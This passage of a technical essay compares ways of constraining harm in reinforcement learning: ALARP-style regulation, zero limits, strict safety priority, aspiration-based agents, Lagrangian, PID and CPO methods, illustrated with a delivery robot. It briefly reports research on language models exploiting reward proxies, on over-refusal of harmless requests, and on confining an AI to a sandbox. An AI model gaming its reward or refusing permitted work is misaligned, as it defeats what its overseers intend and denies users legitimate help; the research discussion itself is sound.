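HSE itself says the ceilings rarely matter. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the ceiling for workers, so nearly all the pressure on a construction firm came from the duty to keep reducing risk.

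How lopsided should the comparison be? In guidance for its inspectors, HSE describes a "proportion factor", the highest ratio of sacrifice to benefit that an employer must bear. It thinks that the factor should be larger for larger risks, but it gives no formula. (HSE has since put that guidance under review, though as of 2025 HSE did not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.)

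Suppose again that a contact does damage worth 2 units of return, so the slow route beats the fast one. Parking the robot would give up 6 units of return to avoid one contact that does 2 units of damage, a ratio of 3. The robot would keep running under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the decision depends on whether a ratio of 3 is grossly disproportionate, although HSE says it could not reject an option if doing so would defeat the very essence of the business.

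In the notation of reinforcement learning, ALARP is roughly

maximise J_R − kvJ_C subject to J_C ≤ d,

where v is the value of avoiding one unit of harm and k, which is greater than 1, is the bias towards safety. With d = 3, v = 2 and k = 2, the robot takes the slow route and causes one contact, whereas the limit alone would let it cause three. The formula is only rough, because HSE wants k to grow with the risk. It also brings back the fixed weight that supporters of limits wanted to avoid, and somebody has to estimate v. For this robot a crude estimate would do, since any combined weight kv between 1 and 6 selects the slow route.

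HSE's treatment of hazardous substances suggests when a plain limit is enough. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes two kinds of limit on what workers breathe in. If a substance had a level below which it did no observable harm, and good practice could meet that level, HSE set a standard with a safety margin, and employers who met the standard had largely done what was required. If HSE could find no such level and the health effects were serious, it set a maximum, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below the maximum as was reasonably practicable. So HSE relied on a plain limit only where harm had the kind of saturation point that Ray and colleagues assumed.

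Asbestos is a current example. The British control limit is 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, averaged over four hours, and HSE (2025) states that staying below it does not make the cancer risk acceptable. The European Union cut its limit to 0.01 in December 2025, averaged over eight hours. HSE declined to follow, arguing that the duty to reduce exposure already leads contractors to design most work to stay well below the British limit, and that training, site discipline and enforcement would achieve more than a lower limit. But experts at an HSE workshop reported gaps in compliance, training and supervision during high-risk jobs, such as removing asbestos insulating board. A duty to do whatever is reasonable is harder to check than a numerical limit, so it depends heavily on competent people and inspectors.

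### When zero is out of reach

HSE warns that "ALARP does not represent zero risk", and nobody can eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it. A delivery robot can brake for everyone it sees and still have a child run into it from behind. If its cost function counts every contact, the robot can meet a limit of zero only by staying parked, and perhaps not even then, since someone could trip over it.

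Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated grid with unsafe squares, where chance moved the agent in a random direction on 10% of steps. The safest algorithm earned no reward. The safety-first objective may not be the cause, because two of their other algorithms pursued the same objective, were only somewhat less safe, and earned the most reward among the safe-learning methods in that test. The safest algorithm may have learned badly, or the last bit of safety may have required giving up the task.

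In another test by Skalse and colleagues, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction, and every algorithm collided about as often as a car that acted at random. The safety-first agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that cannot improve on its first priority works on its second. This behaviour would be alarming in a real car. An engineer who had required zero collisions would at least see that the car had failed, and could keep it off the road.

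Supporters of zero limits have two reasonable answers. One is to accept inaction when the alternative is bad enough. British regulations have banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967, because controlling exposure to it is so difficult. The other is to apply the zero limit to things that the agent controls. The robot can't ensure that nobody will ever touch it, but it may well be able to ensure that it never exceeds walking pace near people. Similarly, one of Wagner and colleagues' examples is a car that must never break speed or distance limits in critical zones. Such a rule is much easier to satisfy, but it leaves some injuries possible. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that SB-TRPO, their algorithm for zero limits, does not guarantee safety on the hardest tasks.

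### The price of strict priority

A safety-first objective will give up any amount of task performance for any reduction in harm, however small. Suppose that a fleet of robots can use one of two routes:

| Route | Return per episode | Serious injuries per billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 999 |

Under a safety-first objective the robots take route B. Over a billion episodes this prevents one injury and gives up 999 billion units of return. The robots would still take route B if route A earned a million per episode, or any other finite amount. At a million per episode, they would give up about a thousand times as much return to prevent the same injury. Shakerinava and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that such objectives are appropriate only where people cannot trade one goal against the other, which may be uncommon in practice. They suggest, for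 example, using such an objective to keep an AI system confined to a sandbox, a closed test environment.

A second problem with the example is that nobody could know that route B is safer. At this injury rate, the company would need about eight trillion episodes on each route before a difference of one injury per billion reached twice its standard error. With any realistic amount of data, chance would determine which route looked safer, and the robots would give up 99.9% of their return because of that.

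The tolerance in Skalse and colleagues' definition solves both problems here. If the company treats differences below ten injuries per billion as ties, the robots take route A. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and it is open to the same complaint that Wagner and colleagues make about positive limits. Its effects can also build up. In one family of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms, the agent applies a tolerance τ at every decision, and they prove that the eventual loss on the top priority is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100τ, so ignoring differences of 0.01 contacts per decision could add as much as one contact to the discounted total.

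A return floor more directly limits how much return the robots give up. A floor of 900 rules out route B, so they take route A. But if a third route had no risk and a return of 1, a zero limit would make them take it instead of route A, however much route A earned.

Giving safety strict priority can increase total harm if the cost function leaves some harms out. HSE puts the yearly risk of death from electricity at around one in a million per person, and points out that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, through heating, lighting and life-support machines. An agent that put safety first but counted only electrocutions as harm would switch off the power, causing more deaths than it prevented.

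## The case for keeping a safety measure within a range

The agent that switched off the electricity had pushed one number as low as possible. Some researchers think pushing a number to an extreme is itself the danger. They would rather give an agent a middle value to aim for, so that overshooting and falling short both count as failures.

### Too much of a good thing

The idea comes from homeostasis in biology, the way an animal keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that AI agents need goals of this kind. Critics of maximising usually point to side effects, such as an agent trampling the garden while it collects food. Pihlakas adds that excess can also harm the objective being maximised. Food nourishes up to a point, but eating beyond that makes the eater less healthy. Pihlakas also expects bounded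 goals to give agents less reason to take extreme actions, because an agent with enough food gains nothing by getting more. For goals with no natural ceiling, such as earning money, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns instead.

To test agents on such goals, Pihlakas built a set of small simulated worlds with 25 open squares. In the simplest, the agent scores points for food. In the homeostatic version, it also loses points whenever its food level falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one. Other worlds add water, coins or dangerous squares. Pihlakas trained nine agents (three standard algorithms, each with three neural network designs) for about a million steps per world, and compared them with random actions, handwritten rules and the language model GPT-4o mini. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

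| World | Random actions | Best of nine trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food and dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best agents learned to collect food and to stay off dangerous squares almost perfectly, but when they could also collect too much food, they did no better than chance. A fixed layout helped a little, and with it the best trained agent scored −72.91 on food homeostasis.

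The penalty for overeating was part of the score, so an agent that maximised the score competently would have stopped eating in time, as the handwritten rules did. The results are therefore evidence that standard algorithms had trouble learning a score that peaks at a middle value, rather than evidence against maximising. The evidence on GPT-4o mini is limited, since it had only one training episode and one test episode in each world.

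Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models a simpler version in text. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume while random changes pushed its level up or down. It earned one point per unit consumed and lost ten points for each unit between the level and its target, unless the gap was ten units or less. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, mostly managed a single level. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption of the second resource until, at step 98, it consumed 320 units when the level was already more than 10,000 units above its target. It earned 320 points for that step and lost over 100,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten episodes per model and did not report how often each failure occurred, so the experiment shows that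 these models could fail in this way but not how likely they were to.

None of these tests puts a lower bound on harm. In the world with dangerous squares, injuries can only lose the agent points, and the two-sided targets apply to food and drink.

### Aiming for a number

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, is motivated by a broader worry that people may never manage to write an objective that is safe to maximise. Its agents instead receive an "aspiration", a value or range for the expected total of some measure, such as a temperature or the number of apples in a kitchen.

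An agent can easily hit such a target on average by working out how to maximise and minimise the total, then tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post from the project, proves that this works and explains why nobody should do it. For example, an agent asked to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, because the average temperature would be exactly right.

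The post's own algorithm looks for less extreme actions:

1. For every state and action, the agent calculates the smallest and largest expected total it could still achieve.
2. For each available action, it finds the value in that interval closest to its current target.
3. It picks one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
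4. When it sees the result, it sets a target for the rest of the episode, at the same relative position in the new interval as in the old one.

Suppose a household robot should bring back 2.5 apples on average. If it stays at home, it gets none. If it walks to the market, it can buy one or two packs of three, so the interval of averages it can achieve runs from 3 to 6. The value in that interval closest to 2.5 is 3. The robot therefore walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it goes, which averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

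The robot could also take the bus, which arrives before the market closes only two times in three. The interval for the bus runs from 2 to 4. The target of 2.5 lies inside it, so the robot can take the bus without first choosing at random. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that interval, the robot's new target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Its overall average is 2/3 × 3.75, or 2.5.

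The general proof repeats this calculation at every step. The coin toss in step 3 preserves the expected total by construction, and step 4 preserves it because the targets for the possible next states, plus whatever the agent gains on the way, average to its previous target. The guarantee holds if the original target was achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. Dima and colleagues extend the method to several measures at once, where the target is a region rather than an interval. With d measures, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in that region, and it steers between them.

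Walking and taking the bus both satisfy the instruction, so the robot needs another criterion to choose between them. One option is predictability. The number of apples has a standard deviation of about 1.1 if the robot walks or stays at home, and about 2.1 if it takes the bus. Dima and colleagues also suggest criteria more closely related to safety. The agent could favour actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They recommend making safer-looking actions more likely while keeping some randomness, since strictly minimising any of these criteria would bring back the dangers of optimisation. They reason that an action drawn at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

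In this work, the target usually applies to the task, and safety comes from how the agent uses its remaining freedom. This is quite different from setting a target for the number of people a delivery robot bumps into.

The freedom that a range gives an agent is hard to use well. The project considered an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. One simple rule for avoiding extremes made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third. Another made it wait four days and then harvest two, six and six apples on the remaining three. Under both rules, the agent planned only one step ahead and harvested the maximum on two days, although two apples a day would have been enough.

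### Learning to hit a target

The apple-buying example assumes that the robot has been told how often the bus is late. The project's first agents had to learn by trial and error instead, using variants of Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the expected return from each action. They did well on repeated choices between a few slot machines, where an action affects only the immediate reward, but their results in other simulated environments were mixed.

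In one variant, a setting from 0 to 1 determined how far between the worst and best available actions the agent aimed at each step. With the slot machines, the return rose in proportion to this setting. But when actions also affect what happens next, a setting of one half may not give half the maximum return. In one small example, the expected return was 20 times the square of the setting, so a setting of one half gave an expected return of 5 out of a possible 20.

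Another variant passed the target forward as in step 4. Early in training, its estimates of future return were too low, so it collected as much reward as it could at the start of each episode and then had to avoid reward later to bring the total down. Subtracting the reward received so far from the target was more stable, although it can leave the agent with a target it can no longer reach. A later version learned the upper and lower estimates separately. It improved on the slot machines and a boat-racing task when given ten times as much training, but did poorly at crossing an empty room.

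The difficulty is a general one, because an agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates. A maximising agent only has to identify the best action, so its estimates can all be 30% too low without changing its behaviour. SatisfIA switched to planning with a known model of the world, which worked much better but avoids much of the problem that reinforcement learning is meant to solve. Dima and colleagues still report that learning looks viable in preliminary experiments with a single measure.

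A two-sided target for harm would also require accurate estimates. A robot needs them to hold its contacts at exactly 3, whereas a robot with an upper limit can allow for error by aiming below it.

### Why harm might need a lower bound

The best reason to keep a safety measure within a range is that the measure is only a proxy for what people care about. The number of contacts a delivery robot's sensors record normally falls when the robot drives more carefully, but it also falls when the robot parks. It might fall furthest if the robot blocked the entrances to the square or sounded a siren until everyone left. If ordinary careful driving leads to about three contacts per hundred trips, a count of zero is slight evidence that the robot is doing something else.

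Research on language models gives this worry some support. Developers often train these models to score well on a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising harder for such a proxy could lower the score from a "gold" model that stood in for the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation can lead a model to systematically exploit small flaws in a proxy, as its outputs shift towards ones the proxy no longer scores reliably.

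*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a remedy by Moskovitz and colleagues that resembles a target. Their method first finds the "proxy point", the score past which further gains on the proxy stop improving the true measure, and then trains toward that score instead of the highest possible one. In principle a company could do the same with contacts, but to find the proxy point it would need a more trustworthy measure to compare against, such as a person watching the robot in the square. A company that has such a measure might do better to use it directly.

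This is a good argument against minimizing a safety measure, but a much weaker one for adding a lower bound, because an ordinary limit already removes the pressure to keep reducing the measure. A robot that is already below its limit gains nothing by clearing the square to lower the count further.

A limit still leaves one way to exploit the safety measure, which is through maximising the reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that generate many answers, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Suppose 1% of generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when it generates 100 answers, and at least 99% of the time when it generates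 500. Wachi and colleagues limit the effect of maximising reward by keeping the final choice closer to the ordinary mix of answers that pass the filter. This gives some support to the aspiration-based approach of not maximising the task measure, but no reason to require a minimum amount of measured harm.

### The shortcut

Suppose someone finds a shortcut for the delivery robot with a return of 12 and 1 contact per hundred trips. Its return is higher than the fast route's (return 10, 5 contacts), and it causes no more contacts than the slow route (return 6, 1 contact).

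| Requirement on contacts | Policy with the highest return | Return | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 | Always the shortcut | 12 | 1 |
| Exactly 3 | Shortcut and fast route equally often | 11 | 3 |
| Between 2 and 4 | Shortcut on three quarters of trips, fast route on the rest | 11.5 | 2 |

With a limit of 3 contacts, the robot takes the shortcut every time. If it is required to make exactly 3, it must take the fast route for half its trips because no other route causes enough contacts, so it delivers less and bumps into more people.

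Holding contacts at exactly 3 goes wrong because it rewards the robot for making contact. An algorithm that enforces a limit never lets the multiplier λ, the adjustable weight on cost, fall below zero, but this target requires a λ of −0.5. The score J_R − λJ_C is then 12 + 0.5 = 12.5 for the shortcut and 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 for the fast route, and the tie lets the robot mix them. In effect, the robot receives half a unit of return for every contact.

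Before the shortcut was discovered, the limit was binding, so the two requirements led to the same policy. They lead to different policies only when the best policy within the limit causes less harm than the target, and in that case people would want the robot to use the less harmful policy.

This also explains why homeostasis seems reasonable for food but odd for contacts. Food level is a physical quantity with a different harm at each end. Pihlakas scores those harms separately, as a penalty for deficiency and a penalty for excess. Each penalty is one-sided because no minimum amount of either harm is needed. Room temperature and drug doses work the same way. Once a designer has translated the quantity into harm, there is no reason for a lower bound.

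### Wider ranges, one-sided targets and side effects

A supporter of ranges could answer that the safety measure was never meant to be held at an exact value. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* uses exact values at first for simplicity, with intervals planned as a replacement. In the delivery example, a range of 2 to 4 does less damage than an exact 3, but the robot still causes one more contact than it needs to and earns half a unit less. If the lower bound drops to 1, the robot can take the shortcut every time, but then the bound no longer affects its choice. So for a robot that maximises return, a lower bound on contacts either makes no difference or makes the robot cause contacts it would otherwise avoid.

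A better answer is to set only an upper limit on harm, which the aspiration framework allows. Dima and colleagues give an example in which each desirable event must have at least a certain probability and each undesirable event at most a certain probability. For the robot, the company could ask for a return between 8 and 10 and at most 3 contacts. The robot could meet both targets by taking the shortcut on three quarters of trips and parking for the rest, which gives a return of 9 and a cost of 0.75. It would have no reason to bump into anyone. It would give up some deliveries, which is worthwhile only if the company distrusts its own reward, perhaps because a very high delivery count might mean that the robot is dumping parcels at the wrong door.

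Even so, a bounded goal doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour. A robot that tried to maximise the probability that its contacts stayed within a range would still have a reason to control the square. Aspiration-based agents avoid this problem because they only need the right average, but that average can include extreme episodes, as the climate example shows. SatisfIA also doesn't rule out that a non-maximising agent might cause another agent to maximise on its behalf.

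The remaining option is to measure the suspicious behaviour itself. If the worry is that the robot will park, a minimum return addresses that directly. A minimum number of contacts is a poor safeguard, since a robot could park on 40% of trips, take the fast route on the others and still record exactly 3. Developers of language models face a similar problem when a model refuses harmless requests in order to be safe. The training method in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores answers to such requests on usefulness as well as safety, so that a refusal can't earn a high reward through safety alone.

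If the designer is worried that the robot will clear the square, they can add a second cost, with its own limit, for blocked entrances or people driven away. A minimum number of contacts would not prevent this, because the robot could drive most people away and then bump into three of those who stayed. The company should still treat an unusually low count as a warning and check whether the sensors have failed or the square is empty, but the robot's goal need not include a lower bound.

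Listing every possible side effect in advance is hard, so researchers have looked for general measures. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that these methods typically compare the agent's effects with a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and penalise the difference. Such a method would penalise the robot heavily for emptying a square. But delivering a parcel is also a change from what would have happened if the robot had stayed parked, so the designer must still decide which changes are part of the job.

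## How algorithms keep cost at a limit

An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the expected cost of its current policy from recent episodes and change the policy if the estimate is above the limit. Most algorithms do this with an adjustable weight on cost, the multiplier λ. Others restrict each change to the policy or track cost during the episode. Depending on the algorithm, guarantees apply to the finished policy, to every update during training, or to every episode.

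### Adjusting the weight on cost

Researchers call the most common approach the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and correcting λ.

Let D(λ) be the highest score that any policy can get at a given λ. A policy within the limit scores at least its own return, because J_C − d is zero or negative, so D(λ) is never below the best return within the limit. λ should move toward the value that minimizes D(λ). In constrained reinforcement learning, that minimum equals the best return within the limit, a result that Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) credit to Paternain and colleagues in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

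For the delivery robot with d = 3, the fast route scores 10 − 2λ, the slow route 6 + 2λ and parking 3λ. D(λ) is 10 at λ = 0, falls to 8 at λ = 1 and is back at 10 by λ = 2. The minimum of 8 is what the robot earns by splitting its trips evenly between the two routes. To the left of the minimum, the fast route scores highest, and D falls by 2 per unit of λ because that route exceeds the limit by 2. In general the slope of D is −(J_C − d), where J_C is the cost of the top-scoring policy. Going downhill therefore means

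λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weight on cost rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The floor at zero ensures that the agent never earns a reward for causing harm.

Suppose η = 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the average cost per episode is 65, then 45, 25 and 15. The last column shows the effect of the same costs under a zero limit.

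| Update | Average cost | λ with d = 25 | λ with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With d = 25, λ holds steady when the cost reaches the limit and falls once the cost drops below it. With d = 0, λ can never fall, because cost can't be negative.

In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, the agent takes only a small step towards the best policy for each λ. A standard algorithm such as PPO makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning it leads to more return than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The Lagrangian version uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. An action that adds 2 to return and 3 to cost has a combined advantage of 0.5 at λ = 0.5, so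 the agent takes it more often. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is −1, and the agent takes it less often. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the SafePO software library's documentation, also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which stops a large λ from causing huge changes to the policy.

### What the multiplier guarantees

The update rule itself implies a limit on average cost over training. Each update adds at least η(J_C − d) to λ, since the floor at zero can only raise it. If λ starts at λ_0 and has reached λ_K after K updates, then

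average cost over the K updates ≤ d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

In the table, the right-hand side for d = 25 is 25 + 0.50/(0.01 × 4) = 37.5, which equals the average of the four costs. If λ stays bounded, the excess over d shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

However, the average over training can meet the limit even when some of the policies exceed it. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the route with the higher score, and η = 0.2. λ rises from 0 through 0.4 and 0.8 to 1.2, where the slow route scores higher. The slow route's single contact is 2 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.8 and the robot returns to the fast route. From then on, it alternates between 5 contacts and 1. The average is 3, which meets the limit, but if the company stops training while the robot is using the fast route, the robot will make 5 contacts in every block of trips.

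A neural network changes more gradually than this, so its cost tends to oscillate. Proofs that λ and the policy converge together usually assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that many policies may therefore violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The guarantee applies to the policy at convergence, and it is rarely certain that a neural network has converged.

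According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for another library, an agent may earn little reward if the learning rate or the starting value of λ is large, and may break the limit if they are small.

### Why a zero limit is harder for this method

λ stays bounded if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. If such a policy has return R and cost C, and the best return within the limit is R*, then the ideal multiplier is at most (R* − R)/(d − C). For the delivery robot with d = 3, the slow route gives a bound of (8 − 6)/(3 − 1) = 1, which is the ideal value itself. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) relies on a bound of this kind to restrict the search for λ to a finite interval.

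At d = 0 no policy can be strictly below the limit, so this argument fails. λ still stops rising for the delivery robot, because the robot parks once λ passes 6 and its cost is then exactly zero. But suppose people occasionally trip over the parked robot, causing 0.1 contacts per block on average. With η = 0.01, λ then rises by 0.001 at every update for as long as training continues. The robot can't prevent these contacts, but the growing multiplier would make it give up any amount of return for the slightest apparent reduction in cost.

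A cap and a small allowance can stop the multiplier λ from growing indefinitely. In *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses how to carry out the calculations in a chemistry simulation, under a constraint on their accuracy. The multiplier is capped at 100 and falls whenever the average violation is below an allowance of 0.0001. The allowance turns a zero limit into a small positive one. Once λ reaches the cap, the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. Both changes seem sensible, but neither enforces a limit of exactly zero.

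### The limit as a thermostat setting

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel instead treated the multiplier λ as the adjustment in a feedback control system. A thermostat is one such system: it measures the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating to keep the room at a chosen temperature, the setpoint. In constrained reinforcement learning, the cost is the measurement, λ is the adjustment and the limit d is the setpoint. Unlike a thermostat that both heats and cools, λ can push cost down but never up.

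In these terms the ordinary update is integral control, because λ is proportional to the sum of all past errors. Such a controller reacts late. In the table above, the cost is back at 25 after the third update, but λ is at its peak of 0.60 and keeps pushing the cost down. λ starts to fall only after the cost drops below the limit, and by the time it is low enough, the cost may be rising again.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms that engineers have long used for this problem. Their rule for PID control (proportional, integral and derivative) is

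λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current error, J_C − d, and I is the running sum of the errors, with a floor at zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are weights the designer chooses, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

With K_I = K_P = 0.01 and the same four costs, λ would be 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. It is higher at the start, when the error is large, and has already fallen by the time the cost reaches 25. (In practice the costs would change too, since a different λ would change the agent's behavior.) If the cost then rises from 15 to 22, which is still within the limit, λ would be 0.44 without the derivative term and 0.51 with K_D = 0.01. The derivative term therefore increases the penalty for cost before the agent breaks the limit.

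The integral term is still necessary because a binding limit needs a positive λ to hold the cost at the limit. When the cost stays exactly there, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the accumulated past errors can keep λ positive.

The mathematics is easiest to see with one adjustable parameter x. Let f(x) be the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return) and g(x) the cost minus the limit, and treat training as continuous in time. The parameter follows x′ = −f_x − λg_x, where the subscripts denote slopes with respect to x. With integral and proportional control, λ′ = αg + βg_x x′. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

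x″ + (A + βg_x²)x′ + αg g_x = 0, where A = f_xx + λg_xx.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x towards the point where the constraint holds exactly, and the middle term acts as friction. With integral control alone, the friction is A, which may be weak. Since a square is never negative, the proportional term can only increase the friction. It doesn't move the resting point, because x′ is zero there.

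### Did the controller help?

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues trained robots in Safety Gym, including a four-legged one with twelve joints. With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. When the four-legged robot had to press buttons under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, proportional control removed most of the oscillation while return stayed high.

A larger learning rate for λ also reduced the oscillations, but it lowered return, because λ then jumped between extremes and in some updates the agent learned almost nothing about its task. Stooke and colleagues added up all the cost above the limit during training in four environments. Proportional control reduced this total for every learning rate except the largest. The derivative term prevented overshoot on the button task. They also made the controller insensitive to the units of reward by rescaling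 the cost part of each policy update to match the reward part. Multiplying the rewards by 10 or by 0.1 then barely changed training.

Spoor and colleagues ran a broader test on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with two limits per task and ten training runs for each combination. They compared the ordinary update, a PID controller, and a fixed weight they picked for each limit after trying 25 values. The table below shows how often the average cost at the end of training was above the limit.

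| Method | Cases above the limit, out of 16 | Largest excess in the eight cases with d = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 7 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary update | 4 | 2.8 |
| PID controller | 7 | 5.8 |

No method was consistently best, and on one navigation task all three missed the limit of 25. The PID controller's worst relative miss was on the same task with a limit of 10, where its cost averaged 27.5. Costs could also end up far too low, as on a task where the robot circles inside a boundary and the fixed weight chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.8.

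This contradicts the earlier results less than it may seem to. Spoor and colleagues measured cost over the last 5% of training, whereas Stooke and colleagues found the main advantage during training. Spoor and colleagues also tried only one setting of the controller, with no derivative term and with weights of 0.0001, compared with a learning rate of 0.035 for the ordinary update. A controller that slow might not have adjusted enough to meet a strict limit. But the test does show that PID control isn't a safe default, because someone still has to tune it. *CSPO* (2026) names the additional settings as the drawback of PID control's smoother behaviour.

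Averages also hide differences between runs. For the ordinary update on the circling task, the mean cost was 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, so some runs probably ended above 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which would make violations rarer but reduce task performance somewhat.

Researchers are still changing the controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that estimates how much unknown influences change the cost and compensates for them. It reduced oscillation in simulation, and the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of it. *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a term that penalises changes in cost, and includes a proof that this damps the multiplier without changing the solutions training can settle on.

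Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the trouble to the score. For a fixed policy, J_R − λ(J_C − d) is linear in λ, so minimising it exactly sets λ to zero if the cost is below the limit and to its highest allowed value if the cost is above. Their method changes the score so that λ responds gradually, and the average cost was within the limit in all six of their settings. This is encouraging, but the six averages give little information about individual runs.

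The same update works for requirements other than a limit on harm. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, require a minimum return when an adversary tampers with the agent's sensor readings. They show that earlier methods, which put a fixed weight on robustness, in effect keep the multiplier constant.

### Checking each change to the policy

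The multiplier reacts to violations after they happen. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to prevent them by predicting the cost of each new policy before adopting it. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions:

J_C(old policy) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d, and

(average difference between the new and old policies) ≤ δ.

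The agent makes the prediction from data it has already collected. For the situations that the old policy encountered, it works out how the new policy would act and how much those actions would raise or lower the cost. This ignores any new situations the new policy would encounter, so the prediction is only reliable for small changes. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

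Suppose that the limit is 25 and the trust region is wide enough to change the predicted cost by up to 10.

- **Cost now 20:** CPO takes the step that most increases the return, as long as the predicted cost stays at or below 25.
- **Cost now 30:** it again looks for the highest return, but only among steps that bring the predicted cost down to 25 or less.
- **Cost now 40:** no allowed step reaches 25. CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores the return.

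CPO's calculations include a multiplier, but CPO computes it from scratch at each update, so it can't lag behind the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that if an allowed step exists and the agent takes it, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount and ε is the largest average change in future cost that the new policy's first action causes in any state. This covers every such update during training, which no multiplier method can match. The trouble is the size of the second term. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it is about 140. If an unsafe step costs 1, even a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the guarantee excludes nothing. To bring the term down to 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, and learning would be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that satisfies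 the limit exactly, but set it aside for the same reason.

In practice CPO did much better than its guarantee. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. In all five combinations of robot and task, CPO kept the cost approximately at the limit, and for the simplest robot almost exactly. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. With a four-legged robot it did well until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply before λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations for the simplest robot but substantially reduced its return. CPO also had some help from a safety margin, because in most of these tests the cost it constrained included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

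Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods later matched or outperformed CPO in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym comparison. CPO is also more complicated to run. With a cost limit of zero, CPO takes only recovery steps until a single update could bring cost to zero. Until then, it behaves like a safety-first agent that is still working on its first priority.

### Keeping an account during the episode

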